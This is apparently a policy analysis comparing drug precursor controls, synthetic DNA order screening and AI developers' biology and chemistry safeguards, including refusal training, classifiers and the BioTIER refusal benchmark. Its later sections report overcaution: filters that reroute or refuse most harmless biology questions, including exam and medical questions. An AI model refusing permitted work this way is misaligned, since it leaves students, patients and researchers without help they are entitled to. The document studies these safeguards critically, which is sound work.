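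Dobkin and colleagues think drugs from outside the state, especially from Mexico, most likely made up for the loss. They also mention that the home laboratories may have supplied too little for the laws to have much effect. They estimated that the laws cut production capacity within a state by about 26%, and American drug officials put the smaller domestic laboratories' share of the country's supply at about 35% in 2004. Together, these figures imply a loss of only about 9% of the supply, even if nobody replaced it. The workplace tests could rule out only changes of more than about 10%, so they might have missed a 9% effect.

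A later study by Freylejer and Orr supports the explanation based on imports. They found that the restrictions more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that buyers switched to the Mexican product. This switch prevented 62% to 83% of the price increase the restrictions would otherwise have caused.

The state laws still did some good by reducing the number of home laboratories, which poison their surroundings, even if people take just as much of the drug. But people buying some cold medicines had to show identification or wait at a counter, and Dobkin and colleagues did not estimate this burden.

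### Why most of the restrictions failed

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), collected all the quantitative studies they could find that met a minimum standard of design. They found 26, covering 37 interventions, 14 of which were effective. Five of the ten restrictions on wholesale trade worked, as did seven of the 25 restrictions on retail sales. The other two interventions, in which the authorities closed companies supplying drug-makers, both worked.

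These counts probably make the policy look more effective than it is. Some interventions are counted as effective because they reduced the number of laboratories, regardless of their effect on the drug supply. After Mississippi began requiring a prescription for the cold medicines, for example, police found 50% to 77% fewer laboratories, but the price of methamphetamine did not change.

The review may also count one success twice, because it credits both a federal law that took effect in 1995 and the closure of a company that year. Studies of the law found that hospital admissions in California fell by 48% and purity by 68 percentage points, while the study of the closure found drops of 50% and 70 points. These results are so similar that the studies may largely have measured the same event. In seven of the studies, Giommoni and colleagues themselves saw a high risk that something other than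 the restriction had affected the results.

Researchers found three reasons for the failures. One was that some laws covered chemicals that drug-makers were not using. In 1989 the United States began to control a chemical used in making heroin, and the price of heroin rose by 93%. In 2005 it extended the controls to mixtures containing the same chemical, with no measured effect, probably because few heroin producers used the mixtures. The later rule may still have been sensible, since it closed off an alternative before producers needed it, but that benefit would not show up in the data.

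Other laws, such as limits on pharmacy sales, inconvenienced people making drugs at home but didn't affect large producers, who buy their ingredients in bulk.

The remaining failures occurred because suppliers found new sources or routes. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules, organised criminal groups took over more of the trade and bought precursors in neighbouring countries that had not tightened theirs. The number of people arrested did not fall, nor did the number who needed hospital care after taking the drug.

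The effects of four well-studied measures differed greatly in size and duration. In the table, the figures for the 1995 disruption come from Dobkin and Nicosia, those for the state laws from Dobkin and colleagues, and the rest from Giommoni and colleagues.

| Measure in the United States | Drug | Change in price | How long the effects lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law on bulk chemicals, 1989 | Heroin | Up 93% | 2 to 5 years |
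| The same law | Cocaine | Up 36% | 1 to 2 years |
| Disruption of precursor supply, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Tripled | 4 months for the price, about 18 months for the rest |
| State limits on cold medicines, 2004 to 2006 | Methamphetamine | No clear change | No effect on consumption found |
| Federal rule on one processing chemical, 2006 | Cocaine | Up 100% | Little or no recovery when the studies ended, 5 to 8 years later |

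The 2006 cocaine result is the most impressive and the one that most needs checking. The share of Americans who had taken cocaine in the past year fell by 32% after a rule about a single chemical. Giommoni and colleagues call for studies of whether cocaine also became scarcer in other countries at about the same time. This is a good test because every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if the American rule disrupted production there, supply should have fallen elsewhere too.

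The evidence has other limits. Of the 26 studies, 20 come from the United States and 23 concern methamphetamine. None covers fentanyl or other synthetic opioids, and the most recent intervention they examine dates from 2010. Illicit drug makers have since become much better at getting around the lists of controlled chemicals.

### Designer precursors and the EU's response

A designer precursor is a chemical closely related to a controlled one and developed purely to avoid the controls. It has no known lawful use outside research. Designer precursors began to appear in the EU around 2010, and by 2023 they made up about 90% of the key precursors (those containing the drug's core molecule) seized there, according to the Commission's impact assessment.

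The Commission usually responded by adding each new chemical to the list, and traffickers then abandoned it for another. It listed one substitute for a controlled amphetamine precursor in late 2013, and seizures of that substitute dropped sharply. By 2018 a second had replaced it, and traffickers were already moving to a third because they expected the Commission to list the second. The Commission listed both in 2020, seizures of both fell, and further substitutes followed. Listing a chemical gives officials more power to seize it, so the falls in seizures probably reflect a real change in what traffickers were using.

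Adding a chemical to the list can easily take a year, and the Commission says that traffickers need less time than that to design a new chemical. Police and customs officers then have trouble recognising it, because it may have no standard name or customs code, and their portable scanners identify chemicals by comparing them with a library of known ones.

EU law already had something like a general purpose criterion for this situation, a "catch-all clause" that allows member states to act against suspicious transactions in unlisted chemicals. It did not work well, partly because few countries adopted the necessary national rules, since the clause does not oblige them to. Those that wanted to use it had difficulty gathering enough evidence to justify intervening when a chemical was unlisted. For trade across the EU's borders, the clause lets officials stop a shipment but does not provide for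 seizing it, so a trafficker might lose little by trying again.

Governments can also control whole families of related chemicals, including members that nobody has used yet. The United States, Canada, Mexico, Argentina and China have introduced such controls. In March 2024 the United Nations' drug commission voted to control several chemicals related to known precursors, most of which no authority had ever detected. Family controls remove the delay, because a new variant is illegal from the day someone makes it. They also cover chemicals that researchers may legitimately want, and some companies told the Commission that the fight against designer precursors had already made research on new chemicals harder and more expensive.

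On 3 December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's two laws on drug precursors with a single regulation that would ban designer precursors. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the plan by 85 votes to four in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The committees want to let universities, researchers and businesses use certain banned substances for legitimate work if they notify the authorities or obtain a licence. They would also let a country temporarily restrict a new chemical that poses a serious or imminent threat, while the Commission takes up to three months to assess whether the whole EU should follow. Negotiations with the Council, which represents national governments, cannot start until it has agreed its own position.

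The EU still controls new chemicals one at a time or in small groups. Its drugs agency, EUDA (2026), assessed nine more precursors in 2025 and announced controls on them in April 2026. The controls took effect on 18 September.

### When limits on ingredients work

The drug studies suggest that a restriction's effects last longest when producers have few substitutes for the ingredient. Methamphetamine producers can change ingredients and relocate fairly easily, and the effects of restrictions on them typically faded within two years. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternatives and cannot move as easily. Giommoni and colleagues give this as the reason why the effects of restrictions on heroin and cocaine precursors often lasted longer. The explanation fits the pattern, but it rests on only three studies of cocaine and one of heroin.

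Controls also work better when there are few suppliers. Dobkin and colleagues point out that the main methamphetamine precursors of the 1990s and 2000s came from a complex industrial process that only a small number of firms could run, so closing one dishonest company could disrupt a whole market. After the Mexican authorities closed one such company in 2007, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and by 48% in Texas. By contrast, there are thousands of pharmacies, and each sells only a little. Having few suppliers at home does not help if buyers can turn to suppliers abroad, as the Czech case shows. Buyers may also turn to other suppliers of the finished drug. When American states made home production harder, Mexican producers sold more.

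Limits on purchases also need sellers to share their records. Take concert tickets, with a limit of two per person and twelve box offices that each keep their own list of buyers. One determined fan can visit them all and leave with 24 tickets. If the box offices share a list, the fan gets two. With five friends helping, the group still gets only twelve, and the friends now have to give their names. In general, if the limit is *L*, the number of separate lists is *n* and the number of people working together is *k*, the group can obtain

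*n* × *k* × *L*

Linking the records reduces *n* to 1 but does not change *k*. An AI developer that monitors accounts has the same difficulty when several people work together or one person uses several companies' models.

The evidence on the effects of linking pharmacies' sales records is unclear. In 2005, Queensland, Australia, introduced a shared electronic system for pharmacies to record sales of the relevant cold medicines. Police found slightly fewer laboratories at first, but the number rose significantly once 90% of pharmacies had joined. Another study found no significant change in arrests for producing drugs, although arrests for supplying them went up for at least a year. The rise in laboratories found could mean that police were using the shared records to find laboratories they would otherwise have missed. It could equally mean that there were more laboratories, and researchers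 who studied the system suggested that small ones had become more common. Giommoni and colleagues found that nearly all the studies evaluated each law as a whole, so nobody knows how much of any effect came from the records and how much from purchase limits, storage rules or stricter enforcement.

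## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order learns much more about each purchase than a pharmacist selling cold medicine does, because its customers have to specify exactly what they want. DNA stores instructions in a long string of four chemical units called nucleotides. A laboratory sends a supplier the order of the units, known as the sequence, and receives the finished molecule by post. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies, and for much routine work. A few sequences come from dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins, and many suppliers check for these before shipping.

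### Why the checkpoint is at the supplier

An airport checkpoint inspects physical items that must pass through a known place before anyone can use them. Ordering DNA is the closest equivalent in biology, because the company that makes the DNA can inspect an order before delivering it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a policy guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU.

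The guide's own assessment, conducted with partners over several months, covered more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. According to the guide, almost every way of engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. An order for DNA also reveals far more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes does. Laboratories can mix many ordinary supplies themselves, but they can't easily replace a commercial supplier of gene-length DNA. Controls on drug ingredients worked best under similar conditions, when producers had few substitutes and few suppliers.

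The sequences are often public, so hiding one more copy would achieve little. Someone who has read a sequence still needs a company to make the molecule, and the company can refuse the order without keeping any information from students and doctors who only want to read about it. This is the main argument for screening physical goods rather than information.

Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so its staff might be expected to rate it highly. Others see it as one measure among many. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who thinks screening is necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. She points out that scientists can alter DNA without making it from scratch. The Sentinel Bio staff also consider controls on collections of live pathogens comparably important.

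### From order to delivery

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules from 2024: the US government's framework, British government guidance, a protocol from the suppliers' consortium and an international standard. All four call for a basic check on every customer and a closer check on anyone who orders a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent.

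Suppliers usually do the basic check when a customer first places an order. IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that publishes forms for suppliers, recommends asking for a name, contact details, a delivery address and an institution. The supplier then looks for the name on government watchlists, confirms that the email address works and matches the institution, and finds the delivery address on a map. These checks can go wrong. Different people share names, and few countries publish a well-organised watchlist. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even when they work at well-established universities.

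Software compares the ordered sequence with a list of sequences of concern. A match doesn't prove much by itself, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones. Some screening programs therefore give a match a lower rating if the gene only does routine work in a cell. These ratings differ between programs, and it takes an expert to use them to make a decision about a customer.

Suppliers have argued for years about how much screening to leave to software. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed that software, with no human analyst, compare orders with a fixed list that the companies would keep up to date. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, this would have been faster and cheaper. Critics thought it less effective than the methods many companies already used, and its backers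 withdrew the proposal by September of that year.

When the software flags a sequence, the supplier has to establish who the customer is and why they want it. Most of these customers presumably have a good reason. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that legitimate research often requires sequences from dangerous pathogens. The supplier may hold a video call, check an identity document, read the customer's publications or ask for a signature from the biosafety officer, who oversees the handling of biological risks at the customer's institution.

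The customer also has to describe the planned use. Many write only "research purposes", and a fuller answer may not help a reviewer who works in another field. At one IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge a set of flagged sequences and reported a "new appreciation for the other side". Strict paperwork rules would not solve this either, because some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, as IBBIS learned when it drafted a form that required an official sign-off from every established institution. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that a malicious person may work at a legitimate institution, so a good affiliation does not guarantee good intent.

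After the review, the supplier fills or refuses the order, and may report the customer. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes the usual arrangement, in which suppliers detect suspicious orders and governments investigate whether a malicious person is behind them. The supplier therefore doesn't have to prove anyone's intent, but reporting a customer to the police is still awkward for a business that depends on trust.

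Human review is the most expensive part of the process. In a study cited in the IFP guide, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a single order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. For comparison, American air passengers pay $5.60 per one-way trip towards aviation screening, about 2% of the average domestic fare.

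### Orders spread over several suppliers

The combination problem arises here because each supplier sees only its own orders. Box offices could enforce a ticket limit by sharing a list of buyers. DNA suppliers would also have to compare what people ordered, because the danger depends on how the pieces fit together.

George Church, a Harvard biologist, proposed a clearinghouse for synthetic DNA orders in 2004. According to Epstein and colleagues, it would have investigated suspicious matches, looked for related orders at other suppliers and contacted the police. Twenty-two years later, the industry has made only early efforts to build one.

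Confidentiality is one obstacle to a clearinghouse for DNA orders. A biotechnology company's orders can reveal which drug or crop it is working on long before it applies for a patent. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first suppliers to screen, tested a program that used its own database of dangerous sequences, so customers' orders did not have to go to an outside database. A clearinghouse would instead gather information from competing companies in one place, where it would be valuable to thieves as well as investigators. Cryptography can let companies compare some records without showing them to one another, but somebody would still have to open the records behind a match to find out what it meant. Many matches would be innocent, since researchers have ordinary reasons to use more than one supplier.

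Sharing information about suspicious customers is even harder internationally. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent companies from doing so, although it is often essential for spotting purchases spread over several suppliers.

A less intrusive remedy is for each supplier to keep its own records and open them only when investigators have grounds to ask. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter to Congress requesting this. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies. They argue that records are useful even when no single sequence would raise concern, and that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone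 could trace it. These records would mainly help the police afterwards, much as shops' records of precursor sales do, and would not stop a well-planned series of orders from being delivered.

Screening against a list can only catch sequences that resemble something on it, whereas screening by function means trying to predict whether a sequence would do something harmful, wherever it came from. Mehta and Hopkins expect standards based on what a screen can detect to last longer than fixed lists. A supplier can run a functional screen on its own computers without exposing the order to anyone else. But predictions of function are uncertain, and each doubtful result means asking the customer for more detail about unpublished work. Some suppliers were already debating in 2009 whether they should try to work out what their customers' genes did.

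Screening software also needs repairs. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues described in *Science* a weakness involving AI-designed proteins, which they had already reported to suppliers. Developers upgraded their programs. Horvitz (2026) reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of four upgraded programs exceeded the American framework's standards, and that newer versions of the other two had improved.

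### How many suppliers have to screen

Tests of suppliers have found gaps in their screening, according to IFP, including at companies that said they screened. Suppliers have little commercial reason to do better, because thorough screening adds costs that competitors can avoid, and the risk seems remote when nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

One might think that a single careless supplier undoes the work of all the others. The Sentinel Bio staff disagree. With the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, they modelled a malicious buyer who chooses a supplier, may fail and may try again. A much simpler version shows the main effect. Suppose the buyer picks suppliers at random. Let *s* be the share of the buyer's orders that screening stops, which is the share of suppliers that screen multiplied by the share of dangerous orders they catch. Let *r* be the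 chance that a stopped order ends the matter, because the police step in or the buyer gives up. The chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*(1 − *r*))

The table uses invented numbers. Suppliers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, and half of all stopped orders end the matter.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
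| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10% to 20% reduces the buyer's chances by only 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 100% reduces them by 26. The fuller model shows a similar pattern. Screening achieves almost nothing at low coverage, but the benefits grow quickly once more than 50% or 60% of suppliers take part. The guide sets a target of 80% by 2030.

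The result depends heavily on reporting. If a stopped order had no consequences, *r* would be zero and the buyer could keep trying until an order got through, which was also Schneier's complaint about confiscated bottles. If every stopped order ended the buyer's attempts, the chance of success at 80% coverage would fall from 44% to 28%.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers screen orders, so the guide warns against publishing lists of those that do. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

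The comparison is less encouraging than it looks. If each car has a 2% chance of carrying a transmitter, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. Someone who needs only a few DNA orders runs a much smaller risk at the same coverage, which fits the guide's finding that low coverage is nearly worthless.

### The law in late 2026

American guidance on screening was voluntary from 2010 until the White House issued its framework in April 2024. The framework made screening a condition of federal money, so researchers with government grants would have to buy from suppliers that declared they met its standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two planned stages of the White House framework. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to compare orders with government lists and check the customers whose orders matched.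 From 13 October 2026, they were also to look for harmful functions in sequences from unlisted organisms, and for short sequences that someone could assemble into a sequence of concern.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 came nine days after the first of those dates. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which includes an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order, and it will take full effect in October 2027.

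NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the new policy for replacing suppliers' declarations with outside checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening services. Approved suppliers must use a service that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

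The health department will also publish a list of approved suppliers under the policy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Buyers need such a list to comply, but publishing it removes some of the uncertainty that the Sentinel Bio staff want to preserve, at least while other suppliers remain free not to screen.

The policy applies only to people and organisations that receive federal life-sciences funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, and the policy does not require suppliers that serve only them to screen orders. It is meant to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found nothing in it to enforce this. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, considers uncertain.

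According to NTI, only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. Both chambers have bills before them. The Senate bill, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, and would add audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Larger companies have supported such laws, partly because they already pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins caution that such rules can favour big companies over small ones, which find compliance harder to afford.

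Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary for both suppliers and their customers, and nobody loses a grant for ignoring it. Its recommendations are stricter in places than the American framework of the same year. For example, it recommends government-issued identification for people who order sequences of concern, which the framework did not mention. The IFP guide reports that the British government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025, and cites an estimate that each £1 spent on it would bring £3.50 in benefits, mostly by preventing pandemics. That estimate depends on how likely such pandemics are and how often screening would prevent them. If the true benefit were less than about 29% of the estimate, screening would cost more than it saved.

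The EU would go furthest with the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. The act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the buyer is. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. The proposal is not yet binding, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

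More than 50 countries already have export controls that require suppliers to screen, and in most places these controls are the main means of enforcement. They penalize companies for sending dangerous sequences abroad without a licence, so domestic sales are largely left to other rules or to none. China has no national guidance on screening, although some of its biggest suppliers have joined the industry's consortium and say they follow its protocol.

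American rules can affect some foreign suppliers through their customers. The Sentinel Bio staff spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening program because its buyers wanted to stay eligible for American grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the United States.

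Benchtop synthesisers are harder to screen because they make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. No supplier sees the individual sequences unless the machine requests authorisation. Under the new American policy, machines that federally funded researchers buy must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked. Gronvall notes that the requirement covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in laboratories, but does not oblige them to.

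## How AI developers filter answers on chemistry and biology

AI developers use several layers of safeguards to try to keep their models from giving dangerous help with chemistry and biology. They write a policy on what a model may help with, train the model to follow it, and run classifiers on requests and answers. Their staff can also review suspicious accounts and close them. When a DNA supplier refuses an order, the published sequence is still available, but an AI developer that refuses a question withholds the explanation itself, which most people who ask about biology want for study, medicine or research.

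### Written policies

Developers first decide how capable a model has to be before it needs special safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to identifying the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks, testing whether its models have reached them, and preparing safeguards in advance. Google calls these critical capability levels, and they cover chemical and biological misuse, among other risks, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Marshall and colleagues report that neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the critical level for such misuse. Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert threshold below it, and Google applied safeguards to both models as a precaution.

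OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two levels of capability in biology and chemistry. A model at the High level could help a novice work with a known pathogen, and one at the Critical level could help an expert create a new one. OpenAI applies its High safeguards to Astra, its new flagship model, and is preparing for models that reach the Critical level. In 2025, it treated a version of GPT-5 as High without definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

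These levels determine when a model needs safeguards, but the developer still has to decide which requests to refuse. OpenAI sorts its test requests into severe, dual-use and benign. It wants Astra to answer general science questions and refuse help with weapons. For ordinary users, it also blocks the riskier kinds of dual-use help, such as troubleshooting experiments on some viruses, improving methods for producing toxins, and scaling up restricted processes. The last two involve chemistry as much as biology. All of these examples are practical help with a task, so a student who asks why a toxin is poisonous should still get an answer.

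OpenAI concentrates on practical help because it thinks an attacker would need repeated advice over many steps, tailored to whatever had gone wrong. It is therefore less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer than about someone who keeps asking. OpenAI presents this view as a hypothesis. If it is right, an imperfect filter can still be useful, because it only has to make a long project slow and frustrating.

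Anthropic sets a different limit for Claude Fable, its most capable model for the general public. It blocks dual-use requests as well as clearly harmful ones, and it treats whole fields as dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. It also blocks what it calls a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter applied only to the early laboratory work could easily have classified it as research on a poison.

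### Training the model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it example requests and rewarding the responses they want. OpenAI's examples include real requests, invented ones and mixtures of the two, based on scenarios of how an attack might happen. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used the safe-completions method, which rewards the model for giving as much help as it safely can. Older methods mostly taught models to either comply or refuse.

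OpenAI tests the result on requests it kept out of training. The table shows how often three successive models responded to biology requests as OpenAI wanted.

| Type of request | Desired response | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign | No needless refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

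Unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 57 in a thousand with GPT-5.6 Sol to two in a thousand with Astra, while needless refusals doubled from 11 in a thousand to 22. Astra still did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so a developer can improve both safety and usefulness with better training. These rates don't show how often Astra refuses ordinary users, because the test includes synthetic requests and requests from attempts to break the model's safeguards.

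OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter policy, under which the model refuses more dual-use requests. The company can switch this policy on in high-risk situations, depending on how worried it is about the user.

### Classifiers around the model

Classifiers provide a separate check in case the model's own refusals fail. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the model so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. A fast program first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model classifies the answer by category of risk, if any, and blocks it if the risk is too high. Most conversations never reach the slower model, which makes it affordable to run.

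Some of OpenAI's classifiers examine activity inside the model while it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another program checks it. The answer then either continues or stops.

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples it produces from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution, on what to allow and what to block. When one of Fable's classifiers detects a forbidden subject, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Developers and outside testers have found ways past such safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect some weaknesses will always remain.

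### The closest thing to a liquids rule

For years, Anthropic's classifiers blocked what it described as a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. But when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Of the safeguards the three companies have described, this one most resembles the liquids rule.

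Anthropic's reasons were also similar. It was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of requests was enough, because well-funded attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research and its models had become much better at practical science. It could not yet tell confidently enough which requests were dangerous, so it restricted nearly all of them and promised to narrow the restriction later. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The broad filter allowed Anthropic to start selling the model sooner and gave programmers and other users earlier access, but biologists were the most affected by the restriction.

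Sending a question to a weaker model is a little like allowing a small bottle through airport security. The user gets some help, but less, and nobody has to find out what it is for. But the amount of help is hard to measure, and it changes whenever Anthropic changes the weaker model. By August, Fable was passing these questions to Opus 5, a newer model than the one it had used in June.

Anthropic narrowed its filter in about two months, while airports waited many years for scanners that could replace the cap on liquids. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model after the change. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model still wasn't usable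 for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable is therefore no longer restricted across nearly all of biology, but its filter is still much broader than one aimed only at weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November version also has strong biology safeguards, although organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

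### How 52 models responded to the same questions

Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio put their 542 BioTIER questions to 52 models from ten developers and published the results in July 2026. They call their three risk domains "Catastrophe Avoidance", "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) and, for the harmless questions, "Related Biology". They counted a refusal as correct for all 398 questions in the first two domains, because they tested the models as an anonymous member of the public would use them.

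The team asked each model every question ten times. They counted a refusal if the developer's system reported blocking the request. Otherwise, three other AI models voted on whether the answer contained the requested information. An answer with a warning still counted as an answer, and a vague reply that avoided the point counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed about 96% of the time.

The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused, while the least cautious, an open-weight model, refused 5.6%. All 52 models consistently refused just ten of the 398 questions, so developers evidently disagree about which questions models should refuse, or at least about how strictly to enforce those limits. Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

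Models from the same developer can differ in how strict they are. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the same questions. This is consistent with the written policies, which reserve the strongest safeguards for the most capable models.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models, and Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that these models mostly refused harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio deliberately included many such questions, so the result does not mean that Sonnet 4.6 refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

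The table compares some of the results. Those for OpenAI's two models come from its system card, which reports tests that SecureBio ran with the same questions.

| Model | Share refused of questions it should refuse | Share answered of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | 73.5% | Within about 2 points of May |
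| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2026 | 45.5% | About 98% or more |

Marshall and colleagues conclude that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions, and their best evidence is the change in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between May and July, its refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points on risky questions and barely changed on harmless ones. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in May. Google had apparently added a classifier that could tell the two kinds of question apart fairly well.

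It is less clear that the strictest models could do the same. Every model that refused more than 90% of the risky questions also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra refused risky questions about 17 percentage points more often than its predecessor, but answered harmless ones about 4 points less often. A classifier can presumably block obviously dangerous questions while refusing few harmless ones, but questions near the boundary are harder to sort.

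The results also cast doubt on how narrow Anthropic's earlier filters were in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the 398 risky questions, so it answered about 20. Even if all 20 concerned dual-use research, it must have refused at least 86% of the 149 questions in that domain. Opus 4.8 also answered in place of Fable 5 at launch, so a virologist whose question Fable passed on might have got no answer from either model.

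The scores also do not measure whether an answer was accurate or would have helped anyone do harm. The team asked single questions in English, without trying to get round a refusal or continuing the conversation. Results can go out of date within weeks. Between May and July, GPT-5.5's score on the risky questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and that of Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, although no funder had a role in designing it or saw the paper before submission.

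Chemistry has had much less of this kind of testing. BioTIER includes toxins but is otherwise about biology, and SecureBio lists chemical risks among its future plans. OpenAI's scores for severe, dual-use and benign requests cover only biology. Developers say they filter both subjects, but outsiders have much less evidence of how well they filter chemistry.

### Over-refusal in everyday use

Developers' figures on false positives are hard to interpret. The figure Anthropic gave at Fable 5's launch, under 5% of sessions, covers every classifier on the model, including those for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It is also an average over all users, most of whom were probably not asking about biology, so it could be low even if the filter blocked every session on that subject. If one session in 50 concerned biology and the filter rerouted all of them, they would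 make up only 2% of all sessions.

An informal test published on the website seconds0 in June 2026 suggests that this was close to what happened. The tester gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam collection to Fable 5. The model's safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and the tester is anonymous, but the result fits Anthropic's statement that it was rerouting most biology requests. The same policy may also explain Fable 5's refusals of medical exam questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*.

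Anthropic didn't dispute that the filter caught harmless requests. It wrote in August that it had expected the launch filter to frustrate biologists and had accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. The update addressed many complaints from students and patients, but professional researchers got only a promise that they would be able to apply for access.

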